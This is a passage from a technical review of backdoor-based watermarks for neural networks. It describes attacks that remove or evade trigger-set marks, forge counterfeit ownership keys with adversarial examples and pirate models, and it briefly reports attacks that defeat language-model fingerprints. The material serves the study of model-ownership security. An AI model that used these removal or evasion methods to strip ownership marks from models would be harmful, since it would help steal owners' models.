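Weight shifting was also designed to attack other watermarking schemes. It moves every convolutional filter away from the average filter of its layer, sometimes adds noise, and then fine-tunes the network to recover accuracy. It removed Adi's watermark on CIFAR-10, which suggests that a large enough disturbance followed by fine-tuning can remove the watermark even if the attack was designed for another scheme.

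Regularisation succeeded in the test by Lukas and colleagues but failed in the later one by Lu and colleagues. Lukas and colleagues gave the thief a third of the training set, which is more than 16,000 images for CIFAR-10, while Lu and colleagues gave theirs only 1,000.

Lu and colleagues embedded the mark during training, while Lukas and colleagues added it by fine-tuning a finished model, which the 2018 paper had found to be the weaker method. Lukas and colleagues' results for regularisation and weight shifting may therefore overstate how weak a mark is when it is embedded from scratch. This matters less for extraction, because the copy starts without the owner's weights, and Shafieinejad and colleagues had already copied models that learned the trigger set together with the ordinary images.

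A bigger limitation of the extraction results is the data the thief needs. Lukas and colleagues let the thief query the model with the owner's entire training set, without its labels. With less data, transfer learning on CIFAR-10 still succeeded with about 5,000 images, while retraining needed about 20,000. On ImageNet, both needed at least 500,000 images, or roughly 40% of the training set. When the thief used Knockoff Nets with images from another domain, copies of CIFAR-10 models kept almost all of the watermarks, and copies of ImageNet models were too inaccurate to be useful.

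### A thief with fewer suitable images

Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, tested attacks by a thief in that position. Their thief has the stolen weights, half of the test set (5,000 images for CIFAR-10) and images from another dataset, which the stolen model labels. They also compared eleven schemes, although not the same eleven, and used five datasets, including GTSRB (German traffic signs) and TinyImageNet.

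The "abstract" scheme is Adi's, with the watermark embedded during training. Every marked model gave the assigned label on all the trigger images, and test accuracy differed from that of unmarked models by at most 0.18 points. This supports the 2018 claim that the watermark does not harm the model.

Lee and colleagues ran each removal attack in a standard and an adaptive version. The adaptive thief knows the type of watermark and tries to manufacture substitutes for the trigger images. For each class y, the thief trains an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, on abstract pictures from the internet. It minimises

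L = L_ae(x, x′) + λ · L_f(y, f(x′)),

where x is the original picture, x′ is the autoencoder's version of it and f is the stolen model. The first term keeps x′ close to x, and the second pushes the stolen model to assign x′ to class y. The thief then gives these pictures random other labels and adds them to the training data, hoping that the network will unlearn the real trigger set as well. For pruning, the thief uses the pictures to find the neurons that respond most to triggers.

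The table shows the watermark accuracy that remained for the abstract scheme, with the standard attack first and the adaptive attack second.

| Dataset | Classes | Fine-tuning | Copying | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 51% / 45% | 41% / 39% | 73% / 78% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 51% / 83% | 35% / 48% | 100% / 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 60% / 54% | 24% / 27% | 100% / 97% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 100% / 100% | 65% / 66% | 74% / 3% |
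| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 26% / 23% | 2% / 2% | 100% / 98% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that their adaptive attacks break all eleven schemes. For Adi's scheme, that depends on the threshold, the minimum share of watermark labels a model must match to count as stolen. They reported results for thresholds from 10% to 80% without choosing one. At 80%, most of the fine-tuned and copied models escape detection. But an unrelated ten-class model would match 24 of 100 random labels only about once in 25,000 tries, so even the CIFAR-10 copy's matches are good evidence of theft. The CIFAR-100 copy matched only 2% of the labels, but that is not a real success either, because copying greatly reduced test accuracy on both CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The clearest success is adaptive pruning on TinyImageNet, after which the model matched only 3% of the labels.

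Knowing the scheme didn't help the thief much elsewhere, and on GTSRB it made fine-tuning much less effective. The limited benefit is plausible because a trigger set of unrelated pictures with random labels has no common pattern for an autoencoder to learn. The fine-tuning results also depend on the learning rate, as Chen and colleagues would have predicted. Lee and colleagues used their lowest rate, 0.0001, on TinyImageNet, where the watermark survived completely.

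The copying results look inconsistent with those of Shafieinejad and colleagues, whose MNIST copy kept 8.6% of the watermark, compared with 41% for Lee's. The query images probably explain much of the gap. Shafieinejad's attacker had 30,000 handwritten digits, while Lee's had 5,000 digits and added pictures of clothing. Pictures from outside the task are more like abstract trigger images, so the model's outputs for them may reveal more of what it memorised. Adi's watermark also survived Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10, which fits this explanation.

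### Evading the check without removing the mark

A thief who runs the stolen model as a service can leave the watermark in place and interfere with the owner's test instead. In *Have You Stolen My Model?*, Hitaj and Mancini (2018) proposed two ways to do this.

In one attack, the thief steals several models for the same task from different owners and returns the answer that gets the most votes. Only one of the models has memorised any given trigger image, so the others usually outvote it. Hitaj and Mancini trained seven MNIST networks, each with its own set of ten trigger images. An owner could confirm about 25% of the watermark when all seven networks voted and 34% when three did.

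The attack succeeds largely because those trigger sets are small. Two or three matches out of ten are almost no evidence when one is expected by chance. With 100 trigger images, as in the 2018 paper, the same 25% would be 25 matches, which an unrelated model would reach less than once in 75,000 tries. For ImageNet, Hitaj and Mancini put the confirmed share at around 15% with seven models, which would be overwhelming evidence with 1,000 classes. The vote defeats the strict Verify algorithm, but it does not defeat a threshold based on the number of matches expected by chance.

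Their other attack needs only one stolen model. The thief uses the model's internal features to train a small detector that separates ordinary photographs from abstract pictures, and returns a random label whenever the detector flags a trigger image. Detectors built on five ImageNet networks were 93% to 96% accurate. If the errors fall equally on both kinds of picture, four to seven of 100 trigger images still escape detection, and an unrelated 1,000-class model would match four or more of the 100 trigger labels by chance less than once in 250,000 tries. Honest customers would also get random labels for 4% to 7% of their queries.

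Lee and colleagues built a different detector that doesn't need examples of abstract pictures. They trained one autoencoder per class on ordinary images and flagged any picture that the autoencoder reproduced badly. On equal numbers of trigger and ordinary images, the detector was right 99.5% of the time on MNIST, 87% on GTSRB, 81% on CIFAR-100, 67.5% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on TinyImageNet, where guessing would give 50%. They set it to flag very few ordinary images. If it does, its 67.5% score on CIFAR-10 means that it catches only about 35% of the trigger images, so the model's owner could still confirm most of the watermark. Evasion worked well on handwritten digits, which look nothing like abstract art, and much less well on varied colour photographs.

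### Fingerprints in language models

Owners of language models have adopted a similar idea, training a model to give secret responses to secret prompts, and attacks have again defeated schemes that were claimed to be robust. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, argue that earlier tests mostly covered harmless changes such as further fine-tuning and merging models. They designed attacks for the weaknesses of ten recent fingerprinting schemes and bypassed all ten while keeping the models useful. Ordinary fine-tuning can also remove some fingerprints. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that fine-tuning three language models on chat data erased one earlier fingerprint, SF, from all three. Another, IF, disappeared from two and kept a 40% success rate in the third. The paper's own fingerprint survived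 every test in all three models, but its designers ran those tests, as Adi and colleagues did for the 2018 fine-tuning tests of their watermark.

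## What the security proof covers, and false claims of ownership

Theorem 1 shows that an efficient thief cannot remove the watermark if backdoors in neural networks have a property called persistency. Nobody has proved that they do. Several teams have removed the watermark, which is consistent with the theorem but suggests that the persistency assumption is false.

### What persistency assumes

Persistency means that removing the backdoor is never easier than training a model from scratch. If a procedure can turn a marked model into an accurate model without the backdoor in time t, it can also turn any other model, even a useless one, into an accurate model in time t.

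Adi and colleagues limit the attacker's running time, t, because an attacker can always train a new network. The limit in their formal unremovability game is too loose, since it allows any polynomial-time attacker who can look up correct labels. Ordinary training meets both conditions, so an attacker could win by training a new network without using the stolen one. The proof excludes this attack by assuming that t is much shorter than the training time.

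Adi and colleagues first prove that the published commitments don't help the thief. They replace the commitments, one at a time, with commitments to an unrelated trigger set. Because a commitment hides its content, no replacement noticeably changes the thief's chance of success, so the thief must do equally well with an unrelated verification key. They then apply persistency. A thief who removes the backdoor in time t has a procedure that makes any bad model accurate in time t, which contradicts the assumption that training takes much longer. The theorem's claims about neural networks therefore rest entirely on persistency, because the cryptography deals only with the commitments.

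The definition also fits the scheme only loosely. It describes the thief's model as at least 1 − ε accurate on the backdoor, which seems to mean that the model now gives the trigger images their correct labels. A thief needs much less than that, because Verify rejects a model once more than a fraction ε of its answers differ from the assigned labels. Abstract trigger images also have no correct labels.

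The retraining experiments give a rough test of persistency. With a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training data, Chen and colleagues could make an unmarked model with an error of at most 10% from the stolen weights, but not from scratch. That comparison holds the amount of data constant, but not the training time. Shafieinejad and colleagues, who report times, needed only about a fifth as long to reach the same CIFAR-10 accuracy from the stolen weights as from random weights. Input smoothing, which could defeat the mark in Lukas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, is an even clearer counterexample, because it requires no retraining and would not make a useless model useful.

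Shafieinejad and colleagues also point out that the 2018 paper does not prove persistency, and they argue that their query attack refutes it by removing the watermark without any correct labels. But on CIFAR-10 that attack took longer than the owner's training, and the theorem does not cover a thief who spends that long. Shafieinejad and colleagues also say that Adi claimed persistency for a thief with unlimited computing time and limited access to correct labels. Adi and colleagues mention this only as another possible definition, and they chose to limit time because cryptographers usually define security that way. If they had limited labels instead, the query attack would be strong evidence against persistency, since it used no correct labels and lost at most 3.7 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

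### Unforgeability and counterfeit keys

The proof of unforgeability is on firmer ground because it depends on the commitments and not on persistency. Suppose that an attacker who has the marked model and the verification key can produce a marking key that passes Verify. Adi and colleagues show how to use this attacker to break a commitment:

1. Take a commitment c that somebody else made.
2. Mark a model as usual, but replace the first image commitment in the verification key with c.
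3. Give the model and the altered key to the attacker, who cannot notice the change because c hides its content.
4. If the attacker's marking key passes Verify, it includes an image and a random string that open c.

The attacker knows nothing about the content of c, so this image is almost certainly not the original. The same commitment would then open to two different contents, which a secure commitment scheme makes infeasible.

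A rival therefore cannot pass verification against the owner's commitments. But the unforgeability game does not cover a rival who publishes other commitments and asks the judge to check those.

Making such a key is easy for anyone who has the model. In an ambiguity attack, the rival takes ordinary pictures, chooses a label for each, and adjusts its pixels until the model gives that label. Lee and colleagues did this with copies of models that had carried Adi's watermark. The counterfeit trigger sets scored 100% on all five datasets, with almost invisible changes. Adi and colleagues had argued that choosing images and labels at random makes attacks based on backpropagation, the method used to calculate such changes, extremely hard. Random choice may protect the owner's trigger set, but it does not stop a rival from making a different one.

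Timestamps can settle this kind of dispute. A rival can make a counterfeit key only after getting the model, so an owner who published a timestamped key before releasing the model has the earlier date. But Adi and colleagues require publication only before anyone runs Verify, so a rival could get the model, make a counterfeit key, publish it, and then go to the judge. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that timestamping needs a trusted third party or a blockchain, and that they know of no existing model with a timestamp.

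### Images that the claimant chooses

Non-trivial ownership is the claim that a rival cannot get around the timestamps by publishing a key before the target model exists. To prove it, Adi and colleagues divide the rival's trigger images into n₁ images that have a correct label, such as photographs of cats, and n₂ that have none, such as abstract pictures.

For the abstract pictures, the proof assumes that the model's answers are random, so with |L| classes the expected number of mismatches is n₂(|L| − 1)/|L|. For the photographs, the reasoning is that the model is wrong on at most a share ε, so at least (1 − ε)n₁ of its answers are correct and differ from the assigned wrong labels. Since ε is below one half, the total number of mismatches exceeds what Verify allows.

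This reasoning works against a rival who guesses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random variables, limits the probability of passing with |T| abstract images to

exp(−2|T| · (1 − ε − 1/|L|)²).

For 100 images, ten classes and ε = 6%, the limit is below 10^-61.

The argument about photographs has a gap, because the error rate ε is an average over randomly drawn images, but the rival chooses the images. A classifier that is wrong on 6% of photographs overall can be wrong on all of a hundred photographs altered to fool it. The rival doesn't need to see the classifier, because pictures altered to fool one network, called adversarial examples, often transfer, meaning that they also fool other networks trained for the same task. Adi and colleagues knew this, and criticised another watermark for depending on whether adversarial examples transfer.

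### Accusing an innocent developer

Liu and colleagues (not the group that tested random erasing) used this gap to claim models that the accuser had never seen. The accuser trains a model on data similar to the victim's, along with k extra models. For a photograph with correct label y, the accuser looks for an altered version x̂ that maximises

L(F_A(x̂), y) + (1/k) · Σ L(F_i(x̂), y), summed over the extra models.

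Here F_A is the accuser's model, F_i is one of the extra models, and L measures how far a model's answer is from y. The accuser changes the pixels in 100 small steps, within a limit that keeps the picture recognisable, and records the wrong label that results. After doing this for 100 photographs, the accuser commits to the pictures and labels and publishes the commitments with a timestamp.

When a competitor later releases a model, this key passes the first checks. Its assigned labels are all wrong, as Verify requires. Its commitments open correctly, and its timestamp is older than the competitor's model. The remaining check is whether the competitor's model gives the assigned labels.

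Liu and colleagues compared the match rates with three thresholds. The low threshold is the highest match rate among unrelated models, the high threshold is the lowest match rate among models copied from the owner's, and the middle threshold is an average over both groups.

| Target | Low / middle / high threshold | Different data and design | Different data, same design | Same data, different design |
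|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% / 29% / 48% | 94.3% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 15% / 23.5% / 32% | 72.6% | 93.7% | 84.6% |
| Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face analysis service | 25.7% / 42.4% / 59% | 68.4% | not tested | not tested |

Every false claim exceeded even the high threshold, but the strict Verify rule would stop some of them. In the hardest CIFAR-10 test, the victim's model had a test error of 13.7%. With ε at that level, Verify allows 13 mismatches in 100, and the false key had about six, so it would pass. The corresponding ImageNet key had about 27 mismatches where Verify would allow 14, so Verify would reject it. The lower thresholds that later researchers adopted to catch damaged copies therefore make false accusations easier.

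The attack takes little computation. For CIFAR-10, making the trigger set took 13.6 minutes on one graphics processor, plus 18 minutes to train each of the ten extra models, and the accuser can use the same set against many later models. The accuser's own model can also be less accurate than the victim's: on CIFAR-10, a model with 75% test accuracy was enough to pass the middle threshold against one with 86.3%.

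The accuser needs data similar to the victim's, so models trained on rare or private data may be safer. Adi's formal game gives the attacker no data, so this attack is strictly outside it, but the proof never uses that restriction. Unlike honest trigger sets, the false ones contain altered photographs instead of abstract images and their labels are not random, but Verify checks neither difference.

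A judge could catch the false key by training several unrelated models and rejecting any key that matches them too. An honest trigger set matches unrelated models only by chance, so it would pass. An accuser might learn to avoid matching the judge's models by bringing many disputes, and Liu and colleagues suggest limiting disputes or making them expensive. In the conference slides for the same work, *False Claims Against Model Ownership Resolution*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues note that the judge can spread the training cost over many cases. The judge could also choose every owner's trigger set, but would then have to take part each time an owner marks a model. A cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the marking procedure wouldn't help, because the accuser can choose misleading images before the proof begins.

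Developers can protect themselves by training their models to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the false key's match from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the middle threshold of 29%. It also reduced test accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long as usual.

False claims also work against fingerprinting, which identifies a model by its existing behaviour instead of training a mark into it. *FIT-Print* (2025) demonstrates them against three fingerprinting methods.

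### Two watermarks in one model

In ownership piracy, a thief trains a second watermark into a stolen model. Adi and colleagues tested this on models trained from scratch with a watermark. They added a second watermark using 100 new trigger images and as many training passes as for the first set, then fine-tuned the models. The original watermark survived and its accuracy rose, while the new one's accuracy dropped sharply. They left resistance to piracy out of the theorem because they could not prove both that nobody can remove a watermark and that the thief's watermark is removable. The fine-tuning used the low learning rate at which watermarks trained in from scratch survive, so the original might not outlast the new one under stronger retraining.

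Lee and colleagues argue that two watermarks in one model produce a stalemate, because the trigger sets alone do not show who is lying. A judge could resolve it by asking both parties for an accurate model with no watermark. If the owner marked a finished model, they can provide the version from before marking, while the thief has only marked copies. An owner who used Adi's stronger method never had an unmarked version and would have to train one. A thief who can copy the model without its watermark would also pass the test, although Lee and colleagues reply that such a thief would use the clean copy and avoid a dispute.

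They therefore tested attacks in which a thief copies the model to weaken the owner's watermark, then either trains a new watermark into the copy or makes a counterfeit trigger set for it. The table shows how many of each party's assigned labels the resulting model matched.

| Dataset | New watermark: thief / owner | Counterfeit trigger set: thief / owner |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 89% / 28% | 100% / 41% |
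| GTSRB | 99% / 32% | 100% / 35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% / 17% | 100% / 24% |
| TinyImageNet | 100% / 61% | 100% / 65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 2% |

Lee and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model loses at most five points of test accuracy. By that rule, piracy of Adi's scheme succeeded on MNIST and GTSRB, and counterfeiting succeeded on those two and CIFAR-10. In every case, the model still matched the owner's trigger labels far more often than chance, so an owner with an earlier timestamp should win the dispute. The thief's higher score means little, because anyone with a model can make a trigger set that scores 100%.

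### Proving ownership more than once

The basic scheme relies on an honest judge to keep the trigger set secret after a dispute. But a black-box check sends the trigger images to the suspect's server, where a thief can record them and use them to erase the watermark, even if the judge is honest. Someone who learns the full marking key could also present it as their own, because Adi's commitments contain only images and labels. Liu and colleagues include the owner's identity in the commitment to prevent this.

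The zero-knowledge check that Adi and colleagues sketched keeps about half of the trigger set secret. People have to judge whether a label is wrong, so the protocol cannot check this for hidden images. The owner therefore commits to 4n images and their labels, and a hash of the commitments selects about half of them for the owner to open. If many of the labels were correct, some would almost certainly appear in the opened half. So at least half of the roughly 2n hidden labels are wrong. The owner trains only the hidden images into the model, and later proves that the model gives the assigned labels on all but a fraction ε of them. Since up to half of the hidden labels might be correct, the tolerated error on the real backdoor rises to 2ε.

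The proof has to cover the network's entire computation on every hidden image, which is why an efficient version remained an open problem. Both parties also need the model's weights to construct the proof, so an owner with only black-box access to a suspected copy can't use it. The protocol doesn't stop the false accuser either, whose labels really are wrong, although a judge could test the opened half on unrelated models.

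### Trigger images from a hash chain

Choi and colleagues designed ChainMarks to restrict what a claimant can choose. The owner picks a secret seed K and repeatedly applies a one-way function F, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse:

B_L = F(K), and B_(i−1) = F(B_i) for i from L down to 2.

The results B_1 to B_L look like noise and serve as the trigger images. Their labels come from the owner's digital signature, which is written in a base equal to the number of classes so that each digit is the label of one image.

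A false claimant can adjust images until a model gives the required labels, or generate a valid chain, but cannot use gradient descent to do both. This blocks ordinary ambiguity attacks, and it should also block attacks using altered photographs like those of Liu and colleagues. The chain also lets the owner prove ownership several times. The owner reveals B_1 first, and the remaining images stay secret for later disputes because nobody can work back from B_1 to B_2.

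A claimant can still guess, since uniformly random labels reach Choi and colleagues' threshold of 14 matches about 12% of the time. In their example, the signature is a hash of the owner's name, so each spelling of the name produces new labels. A claimant who already has the model would need to try about eight spellings on average, unless the judge fixes the form of the name in advance or requires a timestamp from before the model's release.
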